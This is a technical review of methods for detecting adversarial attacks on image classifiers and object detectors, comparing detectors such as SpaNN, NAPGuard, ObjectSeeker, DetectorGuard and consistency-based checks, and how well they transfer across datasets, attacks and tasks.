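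Image sharpness is a likely reason. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and Wang and colleagues enlarged them to 256 by 256 before training. Each original pixel then covers an area of 8 by 8 pixels, so the pictures look blurred and the attack noise becomes coarse. A detector trained only on such pictures could easily mistake the fine texture of an ordinary photograph for an attack.

If this explanation is right, a new camera or different image compression might cause the same problem even when the task stays the same.

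### A face detector that also worked on objects

Three of the researchers behind Perturbation Forgery had already developed SPAD, an attack detector for faces. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained it by adding artificial noise to real faces, without running any attacks. They added the noise separately at each pixel, in blocks, or as small patches of shaded colour around the eyes, nose and mouth. SPAD divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and uses the score of the most suspicious region.

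SPAD, a method for faces, also did well on ordinary pictures of objects, at least against faint noise. Wang and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 to 0.993 on ImageNet for gradient attacks, without the colour patches used for faces. In the later Perturbation Forgery comparison, SPAD scored about 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet100.

Wang and colleagues report that a SPAD detector trained on LFW, a collection of press photographs, fails on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity portraits. They give no score for this test. They resized all the faces to 256 by 256 pixels, so equal image sizes don't guarantee transfer. The two collections still differ in sharpness and background, and the network may have learned details specific to one of them.

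They call the method "domain-agnostic" because of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. That is reasonable for method transfer but not for detector transfer.

The face tests also included very few effective attacks. With a budget of 5/255, gradient attacks fooled the face network ArcFace less than 1% of the time at a threshold that accepts 1% of different-person pairs. Wang and colleagues saw no need for a much smaller budget, because attacks that faint succeed too rarely to matter. But fainter noise can be harder to detect. In a separate experiment, a simple detector trained on FGSM images at 5/255 caught every FGSM image at 10/255 but only 54.3% of those at 3/255. Detecting the weak attacks in the face tests is therefore more impressive in one way, but the scores are little evidence of how well a detector would catch images that fool a face recognition system.

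### When a new attack matters more than a new kind of image

Before building SPAD, Wang and colleagues trained simple detectors on one attack at a time, using CelebA-HQ face photographs of the same people throughout. A detector trained on FGSM caught 99.9% of PGD images but none made with Adv-Makeup, a GAN attack that adds make-up. One trained on Adv-Makeup caught 98.5% of images from that attack but only about 20% from gradient attacks.

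EPSAD has a similar weakness, although it works quite differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, use a diffusion model to estimate how an image would have to change to look more natural. This estimate is a vector, because each pixel value could need a different change. They repeat the calculation with different amounts of added noise and average the results:

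S(x) = average over noise levels t of ∇ log p_t(x_t)

Here x_t is the image with noise added at level t, and p_t is the probability distribution of natural images with the same amount of noise. The average is more reliable than a single estimate because the difference between clean and attacked images varies considerably with the noise level.

EPSAD then compares S(x) with the vectors of known natural images. With a similarity measure k that is 1 for identical vectors, the detection score is:

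D(x) = (average k among natural images) − 2 · (average k between x and natural images) + 1

Suppose natural images have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another. A clean image with the same similarity to them scores 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4. An adversarial image with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2, so the detector can separate the two.

The next table compares EPSAD with SPAD and Perturbation Forgery, using AUROCs that Wang and colleagues measured on ImageNet100 for the Perturbation Forgery paper. LID and LiBRe scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on the first group of attacks.

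| Attack | SPAD | EPSAD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gradient and benchmark attacks | 0.981 to 0.989 | 0.992 to 1.000 | 0.986 to 0.994 |
| CDA (GAN) | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| TTP (GAN) | 0.906 | 0.700 | 0.968 |
| M3D (GAN) | 0.898 | 0.727 | 0.936 |
| Diff-Attack (diffusion) | 0.886 | 0.470 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD (diffusion) | 0.888 | 0.151 | 0.922 |

EPSAD was the best of the three on most gradient attacks and by far the worst on Diff-PGD. Its score of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means that it rated the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one in about 85% of pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting generative attacks to their uneven noise, which could explain a score near 0.5 but doesn't obviously explain one so far below it.

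A better explanation may be that Diff-PGD also uses a diffusion model, which pulls the altered image towards what such models treat as typical and could make it look more typical than a real photograph. In the example above, an image with a similarity of 0.7 to natural images would get a score of 0.6 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.2, lower than the clean image's 0.4. An operator could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, but this would probably cause more false alarms.

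All the images in the table came from the same collection, so a new type of attack was enough to ruin EPSAD's performance. SPAD detected gradient attacks almost as well on objects as on faces, but it was almost certainly retrained on ordinary images, while EPSAD had no chance to adapt to Diff-PGD. The comparison shows that a new attack can be a serious problem even on familiar images, but it does not show that a new kind of image is harmless.

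EPSAD's face results may be the closest example here of a detector transferring between kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues developed EPSAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues tested it on faces using the pre-trained models Zhang's team had published. It scored 0.926 to 0.965 on four face attacks. If the diffusion model was trained only on ordinary pictures, its estimates carried over to faces surprisingly well. But Wang and colleagues don't specify which natural images EPSAD used for comparison. If those were real faces, part of the detector was new.

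### What recent detectors held out

Claims that a detector "generalises" usually refer to attacks it was not trained on. For example, Yang and colleagues trained FeatureLens (December 2025) on one of four sources of adversarial images and tested it on the others. The sources were the attacks FGSM, PGD and C&W, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on the unseen sources ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%.

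The lowest accuracy came from a version of the detector trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet, yet its AUROC was 0.992. Its scores separated adversarial images from clean ones almost perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. An operator could correct the threshold with a few examples of the new attack, but wouldn't have any when the attack first appeared.

Yang and colleagues also tested FeatureLens on images that make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, a different task because the protected model writes text instead of choosing a label. Accuracy was 86.8% at a budget of 16/255 and 98.2% when the attack had no limit. They split these images into training and test sets but also mention using a pre-trained detector, so the result may show either that the method transfers or that a trained detector does.

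The design of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector (October 2026) might suit transfer better. It compares an image with 70 text descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and condenses the similarities into 43 numbers. These include how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. The number of inputs is the same for every dataset and vision-language model, so a trained detector would fit a new dataset or model without new connections.

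Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test whether a detector can be moved to another model or dataset. They trained a separate detector for each combination of three datasets and three models, and changed only the attack between training and testing. After training on PGD, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.901 to 0.998 on four other attacks. The lowest score was for an attack that shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their colours. It is unknown whether the 43 numbers keep the same meaning in another model, and the two ResNets in the GraphRectify experiments show that equal sizes don't guarantee this.

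Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022) tested an older detector, *DAMAD*, more broadly, on new datasets, attacks and network architectures, using nearly 250,000 images in total. The detector combines texture statistics from a neural network with the compressed representation from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Three of the six datasets contain faces, and the others contain ordinary objects or handwritten digits.

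This mix makes DAMAD relevant to transfer between faces and objects, but different datasets can contain the same kind of image. Training on one face collection and testing on another changes the people and the camera. Training on ImageNet and testing on faces also changes what the pictures show, and possibly the task of the protected model. A "cross-database" score averaged over such pairs could look good even if the detector fails on the harder pairs.

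## Do patch detectors work for both image classification and object detection?

Adversarial patches allow a more direct comparison between tasks than DAMAD's mix of datasets. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested four attack detectors on both image classification and object detection, and a fifth on object detection only. One of the four is their own method, SpaNN, which they trained separately for each dataset.

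### Counting clusters at 20 thresholds

SpaNN reads the output of the protected model's first convolutional layer, which responds to simple features such as edges. It adds up the layer's channels to get a single map, with one value for each position in the image. A patch tends to appear on this map as a dense spot of high values. SpaNN then works in four steps:

1. Pick a threshold β and mark a point as active if its value is at least β times the highest value on the map. Repeat this for 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.
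2. Group the active points at each threshold with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins neighbouring points and discards isolated ones.
3. For each threshold, record the number of active points, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters.
4. Rescale each of these four curves to run from −1 to 1, and let a small neural network turn the 80 numbers into a detection score.

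Suppose the strongest response to a clean street scene is 4, and a patch adds a small area with values up to 10. At β = 0.5, the cut-off for the clean scene is 2, so edges across the picture stay active and form several clusters. Adding the patch raises the cut-off to 5, and only the patch stays active, as one compact cluster. At β = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 1, and most of both maps may be active. SpaNN classifies the image by how the clusters change as β rises.

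Earlier methods mostly relied on a single threshold. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that its best value depends on the dataset, network and attack. An informed attacker also has only one threshold to evade.

### Results on four datasets

The protected models were YOLOv2 for object detection and ResNet-50 for classification. INRIA contains photographs of people, and Pascal VOC has 20 object classes. Each test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The results below are for attacks with one patch, which in object detection means one patch per attacked object.

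| | INRIA | Pascal VOC | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Object detection | Object detection | Classification | Classification |
| Clean images set aside for training | About 120 | About 990 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Test patch | One patch for all images | One patch for all images | New patch for each image | New patch for each image |
| Patch size | 20% of the object's box | 20% of the object's box | 32 by 32 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
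| Effective attacks | 23% | 29% | 90% | 50% |
| SpaNN's accuracy, effective attacks | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SpaNN's accuracy, ineffective attacks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

SpaNN transfers between image classification and object detection, and it needed less adjustment between tasks than LiBRe did. It used the same 20 thresholds and clustering settings on all four datasets, and only the small network at the end needed separate training for each dataset.

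### Is object detection the harder task?

SpaNN scored lower on object detection, but the two settings differ in so many ways that this says little about the tasks themselves.

The patches differed in size, for example. A patch covering 20% of a person's box is about 63 by 63 pixels if the box is 100 by 200, but only about 13 by 13 if the person is distant and the box is 20 by 40. The classification patches were always 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image at ResNet-50's usual input size of 224 by 224.

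"Effective" also meant different things for the two tasks. An attack on ResNet-50 was effective if the label was wrong. An attack on YOLOv2 was effective if the clean image had at least one detected object that no box in the attacked image overlapped by more than 50%. This definition counts an attack that hides one person in a crowd, but not one that only changes the class label on a correctly placed box.

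The INRIA accuracy of 0.90 is based on only 132 images, of which 119 were classified correctly. Half are the 66 photographs in which the patch was effective (23% of the 288 test photographs), and the other half are clean. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is more than the difference between INRIA and Pascal VOC.

The most important difference is probably that the patch in the object detection tests was new to SpaNN. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on a patch that Thys and colleagues designed to hide people from YOLOv2, then tested it on DM-NAP-Princess, a patch that another team made with a diffusion model to look natural. In the classification tests, the same attack algorithm produced both the training and test patches, although each patch was optimised for its own image.

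A separate experiment in the paper also tested on the Thys attack. SpaNN's accuracy over all attacks, effective or not, was 0.976 on INRIA and 0.957 on Pascal VOC, compared with 0.966 on ImageNet and 0.986 on CIFAR-10, so object detection no longer looks harder. The comparison may favour object detection, because SpaNN had trained on the Thys patch, while every ImageNet patch was new. On the Princess patch, accuracy works out at about 0.92 for INRIA and 0.85 for Pascal VOC.

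The Princess patch also seems harder to detect even apart from being new. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained a version of SpaNN only on clean images and on random numbers labelled as attacks, so both patches were new to it. With 20 thresholds, its accuracy on INRIA was still lower for the Princess patch (0.875) than for the Thys patch (0.962). On Pascal VOC, it was 0.717 for Princess and 0.842 for Thys.

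### Has anyone moved a trained SpaNN?

Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not test SpaNN on a dataset or task other than the one it was trained on. They say its main limitation is that it must be retrained for each setting, and they leave transfer between settings to future work.

One experiment in the appendix comes close to testing transfer between the two tasks. SpaNN was trained for classification on a patch that other researchers had optimised against the object detector YOLOv3, then tested on a patch that makes classifiers label images as an electric guitar. It still performed well, and in most cases better than NAPGuard, another attack detector in the study. But only the training patch came from object detection, since SpaNN used ResNet-50's features in both training and testing, and the images came from a classification dataset.

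SpaNN should at least run on a new network without new connections, because it reduces a feature map of any size to 80 numbers and rescaling removes differences in absolute counts. Byrd Victorica and colleagues think it could generalise to some extent, because the curves have similar shapes across the four datasets. For instance, the number of active points falls at a lower threshold in attacked images than in clean ones on all four.

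In their plots of the number of active points, the curve for clean INRIA images is closer to the curves for attacked images in both INRIA and CIFAR-10 than to the curve for clean CIFAR-10 images. A SpaNN trained on CIFAR-10 might therefore flag many ordinary photographs of people. The INRIA and Pascal VOC curves, which both come from YOLOv2, are much more alike, so a sensible first test would be to train SpaNN on one dataset and run it on another with the same protected model.

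### Covering the patch and running the model again

Two of the other attack detectors, Themis and Jedi, cover suspicious regions of the image. They were originally designed to recover the correct output, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues converted them to raise an alarm if covering a region changes the output.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) introduced Themis in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. Like SpaNN, it uses the network's first layer. They marked that layer's 200 strongest responses in each of 12,000 images. These formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images, while about 80% of clean images had more than three clusters. When the region with the strongest responses was covered, the object detector found 72.8% of patched objects, up from 17.9%. It still found 97.4% of clean objects with the same kind of region covered.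 The version in the SpaNN study covers each dense region in turn and raises an alarm if covering any of them changes the result.

*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the image's entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are in a small window. A typical adversarial patch has high entropy, unlike a plain wall. Jedi selects regions with entropy above a threshold, discards scattered ones, and uses an autoencoder to fill in the likely shape of the patch. It then paints over that area and runs the protected model again.

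This works only if the attack has changed the output. Suppose a classifier still labels a dog correctly despite the patch. When Jedi paints over the patch, the label stays the same, so there is no alarm even if Jedi found the patch perfectly.

On a test set of 100 clean and 100 attacked images, an attack detector that never flags an image is right about all the clean ones and wrong about all the attacked ones, so its accuracy is (100 + 0)/200 = 0.50. An attack detector that flags 10 images in each group also scores (90 + 10)/200 = 0.50. On any balanced test set, an accuracy of 0.50 means that the attack detector flags attacked images no more often than clean ones.

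| Single-patch attacks | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, effective | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| INRIA, ineffective | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Pascal VOC, effective | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Pascal VOC, ineffective | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, effective | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, ineffective | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, effective | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ineffective | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

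On ImageNet, Jedi's accuracy fell from 0.89 on effective attacks to 0.50 on ineffective ones, as expected from its design. SpaNN's accuracy hardly changed, because it does not check the protected model's output.

A score that mixes effective and ineffective attacks can therefore be misleading. Jedi detected effective attacks equally well on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But 90% of the attacks were effective on ImageNet and only 50% on CIFAR-10, so its accuracy over all attacks works out to about 0.85 on ImageNet and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. From those two numbers alone, a reader might conclude that patches are harder to find in small images.

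Ineffective patches can still be worth detecting, because a printed patch that fails from one angle may succeed from another.

Themis did much better on ineffective attacks in object detection than in classification, probably because a set of boxes can change in more ways than a single label can. These patches are in the middle of an object, so covering a patch may add, move or remove a box even if the attack didn't hide any objects.

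The number of patches also affected Themis differently in the two tasks. With two patches, its accuracy on effective attacks fell from 0.98 to 0.64 on ImageNet but rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on INRIA. Themis covers one region at a time, and the ImageNet patches were optimised together, so the patch left uncovered may still have fooled the classifier. For INRIA, Byrd Victorica and colleagues instead placed two smaller copies of an existing patch on each object, and covering one copy may have been enough for the detector to find the object again.

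Jedi's low scores on INRIA and Pascal VOC may have more to do with the patch than with the task. A patch designed to look natural doesn't necessarily have unusually high entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and still works against realistic ones, so the Princess patch may be especially difficult. Jedi also comes with two autoencoders, trained for different kinds of patch. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used one for classification and the other for object detection, so the scores on the two tasks don't come from a single trained attack detector.

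### An object detector that finds patches

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the object detector YOLOv5 to recognise a single class, "patch". *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) groups NAPGuard with other defences that add a second model to find patches.

Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 different patches, using scenes from INRIA and COCO. Some of the patches look like natural pictures and are hard to distinguish from their surroundings, so during training their detector, NAPGuard, also processes a sharpened copy of each image. The loss penalises differences between the features of the two versions. This encourages the network to rely on fine detail, where they expect to find the adversarial pattern. This training raised average precision from 76.8 to 91.9 out of 100. Blurring regions rich in natural features before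 detection raised it to 92.2.

NAPGuard needs only the image, so it can process a classifier's input images without any changes. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used the highest score among the patches it found as the image's detection score. They describe no retraining and say they made no relevant changes to the original method, so they almost certainly ran the same trained model on all four datasets. That would make this a test of detector transfer, unlike their tests of SpaNN.

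NAPGuard's accuracy on effective single-patch attacks was 0.66 on INRIA and 0.57 on Pascal VOC for object detection, and 0.70 on ImageNet and 0.76 on CIFAR-10 for image classification. Its accuracy did not drop on classification, but it was already low on object detection. Even an accuracy of 0.70 could mean, on a balanced test set, that it caught half the attacks while wrongly flagging 10% of clean images.

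As with SpaNN, NAPGuard's accuracy barely depended on whether the attacks were effective. On ImageNet, it scored 0.70 on effective attacks and 0.69 on ineffective ones. Its accuracy on effective attacks rose to 0.89 when images had four patches, which makes sense because it has to find only one of them to flag the image.

The score of 0.66 on INRIA is surprisingly low. Wu and colleagues took some of their scenes from INRIA's test set, so NAPGuard may have trained on some of the same photographs. They also report an average precision of 98.7 on the DM-NAP family of patches, which includes Princess. The difference may be because their dataset contains hardly any clean images. Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted only 16 among 600 images in its hardest part, so false alarms on clean images would barely affect the average precision. The two teams may also have placed or scaled the patches differently.

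NAPGuard doesn't transfer reliably even within object detection. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), its average precision was 99.5 on INRIA but only 42.9 to 58.2 on four other datasets. On high-resolution images, it often missed the patch or drew too small a box around it. NAPGuard seems to be affected more by the kind of image than by the task.

### Why ObjectSeeker needs boxes

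*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), the fifth method in the study, works only for object detection. It is designed to recover objects that a patch has hidden. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side and then the other, running the object detector on what remains each time. This takes 120 extra runs, but some of the masks will cover the whole patch wherever it is, so the detector may find the hidden object.

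A partly masked object gets a smaller box, which lowers its IoU with the original box. Suppose a mask hides the right half of a motorbike whose box is 100 by 100 pixels. The new box is 50 by 100 pixels and lies inside the original. The two boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000, so their IoU is only 0.5. ObjectSeeker therefore uses intersection over area (IoA), which divides the shared area by the area of the new box alone. Here the IoA is 5,000/5,000 = 1, so the new box counts as a duplicate.

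If a patch had hidden the motorbike, the original output would have no box there, and the IoA would be 0. The version that Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested bases its detection score on the new box with the poorest match. It finds each new box's highest IoA with any original box, then subtracts the lowest of these values from 1.

A classifier gives no boxes to compare. Comparing labels instead would cause false alarms, because a mask that hides the dog in a photograph may leave only grass, and the classifier still has to choose a label, whereas an object detector can return no box. Masking defences for classifiers exist, but according to Xiang and colleagues, those with useful guarantees need information such as the patch's size in advance.

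ObjectSeeker's accuracy on effective single-patch attacks was 0.67 on INRIA and 0.58 on Pascal VOC. The patches' position probably contributed to these results. In the earlier example, a 63-by-63-pixel patch is in the middle of a person 200 pixels tall, so any mask that covers the whole patch leaves at most the top or bottom third of the person visible.

Xiang and colleagues' own results also depend heavily on where the patch is. They calculated the percentage of objects that ObjectSeeker is guaranteed to find, whatever pattern the attacker puts on a patch covering 1% of the image. With the object detector YOLOR on Pascal VOC, this was 58.9% if the patch was far from the object and 18.0% if it could be on the object.

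### Turning a classifier into an objectness map

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) applies classification research to object detection more directly, by adapting a provably patch-resistant image classifier to check an object detector's output. Xiang and Mittal chose this approach because such classifiers already existed, while object detectors had almost no provable defences against patches.

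The classifier is based on BagNet, a network whose features each depend on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch can affect only the features whose squares it touches. DetectorGuard also sets negative evidence for a class to zero. An attacker trying to hide a dog can therefore remove the evidence for "dog" near the patch, but can't add negative evidence to outweigh what remains elsewhere.

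DetectorGuard moves a window of 8 by 8 features across the feature map and classifies each position as one of the object classes or as background. It adds up the scores from overlapping windows, keeps the highest score for any object class at each point, and compares that score with a threshold. This produces a map of where there seem to be objects of any kind.

The last step compares this map with the object detector's boxes. If a large cluster on the map has no box, DetectorGuard treats it as an object hidden by an attack and raises an alarm. If a box has nothing on the map, DetectorGuard keeps the box. Because of this second rule, an object that the classifier misses causes no error on a clean image. This matters because patch-resistant classifiers are inaccurate. The best one available at the time lost over 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures.

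With YOLOv4 as the object detector, DetectorGuard wrongly raised an alarm on 4.0% of clean Pascal VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch far from the object, Xiang and Mittal could prove that DetectorGuard would either find the object or raise an alarm for only 24.6% of objects in Pascal VOC and 10.1% in COCO. For a patch on the object, the figures were 7.5% and 1.9%. These are minimums, since an object without such a proof may still be safe from most attacks.

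The patch's size relative to the window and the objects helps explain the low figures. BagNet's input squares are 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, which is the size of the whole window. A large object can still be detected from other windows, but over 44% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch.

Xiang and Mittal also had to fine-tune the classifier, BagNet, on the boxes in each dataset and choose a different objectness threshold each time: 32 for Pascal VOC, 36 for COCO and 11 for the driving dataset KITTI. The map records only whether there is an object, not its class, so DetectorGuard would miss an attack that makes the detector mislabel an object.

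## Can disagreement between tasks or objects reveal an attack?

DetectorGuard compares an object detector's boxes with a separate map of where there seem to be objects. Other attack detectors check more broadly whether the boxes in, for example, a street scene agree with what other models find in the same picture, and whether the objects plausibly belong together. An attack may break either kind of consistency. A classifier that returns one label has no boxes or combination of objects to check in this way.

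### Matching boxes with masks

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object (its mask) and gives the object a label. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and the box overlaps the area around the mask with an IoU above a limit such as 0.5. The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of two shares:

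C_det = matches / boxes and C_seg = matches / masks

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Suppose there are 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches. C_det is 0.60, C_seg is 0.75, and C is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. The formula simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes and masks, which here is 12/18. If an attack adds 20 false boxes and the 6 matches remain, C falls to 12/38 = 0.32.

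The system flags an image when C is below a threshold. This needs no training and no adversarial images, but both models have to run on every frame, which a self-driving car may well do already.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 driving scenes from the BDD100k dataset. They formed 30 pairs from six object detectors and five segmentation models, and attacked each of the 11 models in turn with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, whichever of its two models they attacked. Most pairs exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The AUC was still about 0.95 against an adaptive attack also designed to make the two outputs agree.

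These attacks raised the total loss, which tends to corrupt the whole output. An attack on a single object could be much harder to detect. If both models find the same ten objects and an attack hides one of them from the object detector, C is still 18/19, or about 0.95. One of the pairs in the study averaged only 0.91 on clean images, so no sensible threshold would catch this attack. The system could instead flag every unmatched mask, but this would cause more false alarms because clean images have unmatched masks too.

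Chen and colleagues tested an attack on a single object on the road. They printed a stop sign altered to fool the object detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the attack detector logged an alarm. A fairly empty road would make the attack easier to detect, because C drops from 1 to 0 when the sign is the only object in view.

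### Why similar networks made the best pairs

Chen and colleagues found that the pairs of networks that worked best had similar designs and similar backbones. The backbone is the part of a network that computes features, before a "head" turns them into boxes or masks. This result is surprising because one might expect an attack on one network to leave a very different network intact.

The next table shows the results of attacking one object detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and giving the altered images to other models.

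| Model | Task | Backbone | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | Object detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| RetinaNet | Object detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | Swin transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

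The attack transferred to the other task almost completely when the backbone was the same. It transferred much less well to a different backbone, even within the same type of object detector.

But the attack caused different errors in the two models. Faster R-CNN reported far more false objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles, and the objects also differed in size and label. Almost no boxes match masks when both outputs are wrong in different ways, but if the second model is still mostly right, its masks can match the attacked model's remaining correct boxes.

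This may be only part of the explanation, because similar networks also agree more on clean images, and the AUC depends on the gap between clean and attacked scores. Results from one pair, Mask R-CNN and a RetinaNet with a transformer backbone, suggest that agreement on clean images matters more. An attack on Mask R-CNN transferred weakly, lowering RetinaNet's mAP only from 29.8 to 18.2, yet the pair's consistency score fell from 0.91 to 0.06.

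Pairs with Mask2Former support the same conclusion. Mask2Former reports many objects even in clean images, so it disagrees with the object detector before any attack, and the AUC for these pairs is relatively low. Yet its mAP on clean images was the highest of the five segmentation models. This is possible because false objects with low confidence hardly affect mAP, while the consistency score counts every object equally. A stricter confidence threshold might improve detection with these pairs.

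### Smaller budgets

Chen and colleagues also tried budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that the AUC falls as the budget shrinks, so the figure of 0.999 holds only for fairly strong attacks. The attacks also do less damage at these budgets, as the mAP of one of the best pairs shows:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (the target) | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
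| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

Missing an attack at 1/255 does little harm because the object detector still works. Attacks around 4/255 are a bigger problem because they reduce the detector's mAP by 38% but leave many correct boxes that still match the masks.

### Comparing edges

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a network that produces a depth map and a segmentation map, which assigns each pixel a class. The outline of a parked car, for example, should appear as an edge in the photograph and both maps. Their method extracts the edges from all three and compares them in pairs. It flags the image if at least two pairs are less similar than a threshold set on clean images.

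The table gives the percentage of PGD images that the method caught on two driving datasets at a 5% false positive rate. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale and describe the typical size of the change rather than a cap on each pixel, so they are only roughly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
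| Cityscapes | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

On KITTI, at budgets of 1 and 2, the method did no better than flagging images at random, which would catch 5% of attacks. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks with budgets of 4 or below can do serious damage without being detected. They also expect weaker results on local changes such as patches, because the method compares edges over the whole image.

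The method does not distinguish attacks from other noise. At a strength of 8 on KITTI, it flagged 96% of images with random Gaussian noise and 97% of those with FGSM noise. A warning might be useful in both cases, since the car's outputs have become unreliable, but the method would also flag a noisy camera as an attack.

Disagreement between the two tasks, depth estimation and segmentation, contributed little to detection. On Cityscapes, the full method caught 75% of FGSM images on average over the six budgets. Comparing the photograph with only the depth map caught 73%, and comparing it with only the segmentation map caught 67%. An operator with a single-task network could therefore use much the same method. Chen and colleagues' method, however, needs both models because it never compares an output with the photograph.

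### Objects that don't fit the scene

An attack can also break the relations between objects in a single object detector's output. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, that label may be out of place beside a zebra crossing. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, an attack detector based on this idea.

SCEME works inside Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies each one. SCEME connects each region to every other region and to the whole scene, and records how they influence one another. For each class, an autoencoder learns what a region's features and connections normally look like. If Faster R-CNN labels a region "speed limit", SCEME runs the speed limit autoencoder on it and flags an attack if the reconstruction error is large.

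This gives a result for each region, so the system can identify the suspect object. SCEME can also detect hiding attacks, because Faster R-CNN nearly always still proposes a region for the hidden object but classifies it as background. Li and colleagues found that the hidden object had no proposed region in fewer than 1% of these attacks.

On COCO, SCEME's AUC was 0.959 for digital attacks that changed a label, 0.984 for hiding attacks and 0.886 for appearing attacks. Much of this came from the features of the region itself. Without the explicit connections, the scores were 0.901, 0.976 and 0.810. (Those features already contain some context, because deep layers take in a large part of the picture.)

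The connections matter more when false alarms have to be rare. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, SCEME caught 54% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% without the connections. At a false positive rate of 10%, the two versions were almost equal, at 93% and 91%.

SCEME depends on Faster R-CNN's internal features and needs retraining if the network changes. Members of the same team removed this dependence a year later. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns the object detector's output into a sentence. Each word gives an object's class and its position on a 3 by 3 grid, for example "bus, middle left". A language model called SCENE-BERT then hides one word at a time and estimates how well the hidden word fits the others. The least plausible object determines the image's score.

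SCENE-BERT can learn from human labels on the training images without running an object detector, so Yin and colleagues could use it with both Faster R-CNN and YOLO without retraining it. It transfers between the two networks, although an AUC doesn't show whether the same alarm threshold would suit both.

| Dataset | Object detector | Attack detector | Wrong label | Hidden object | Added object |
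|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Pascal VOC | YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

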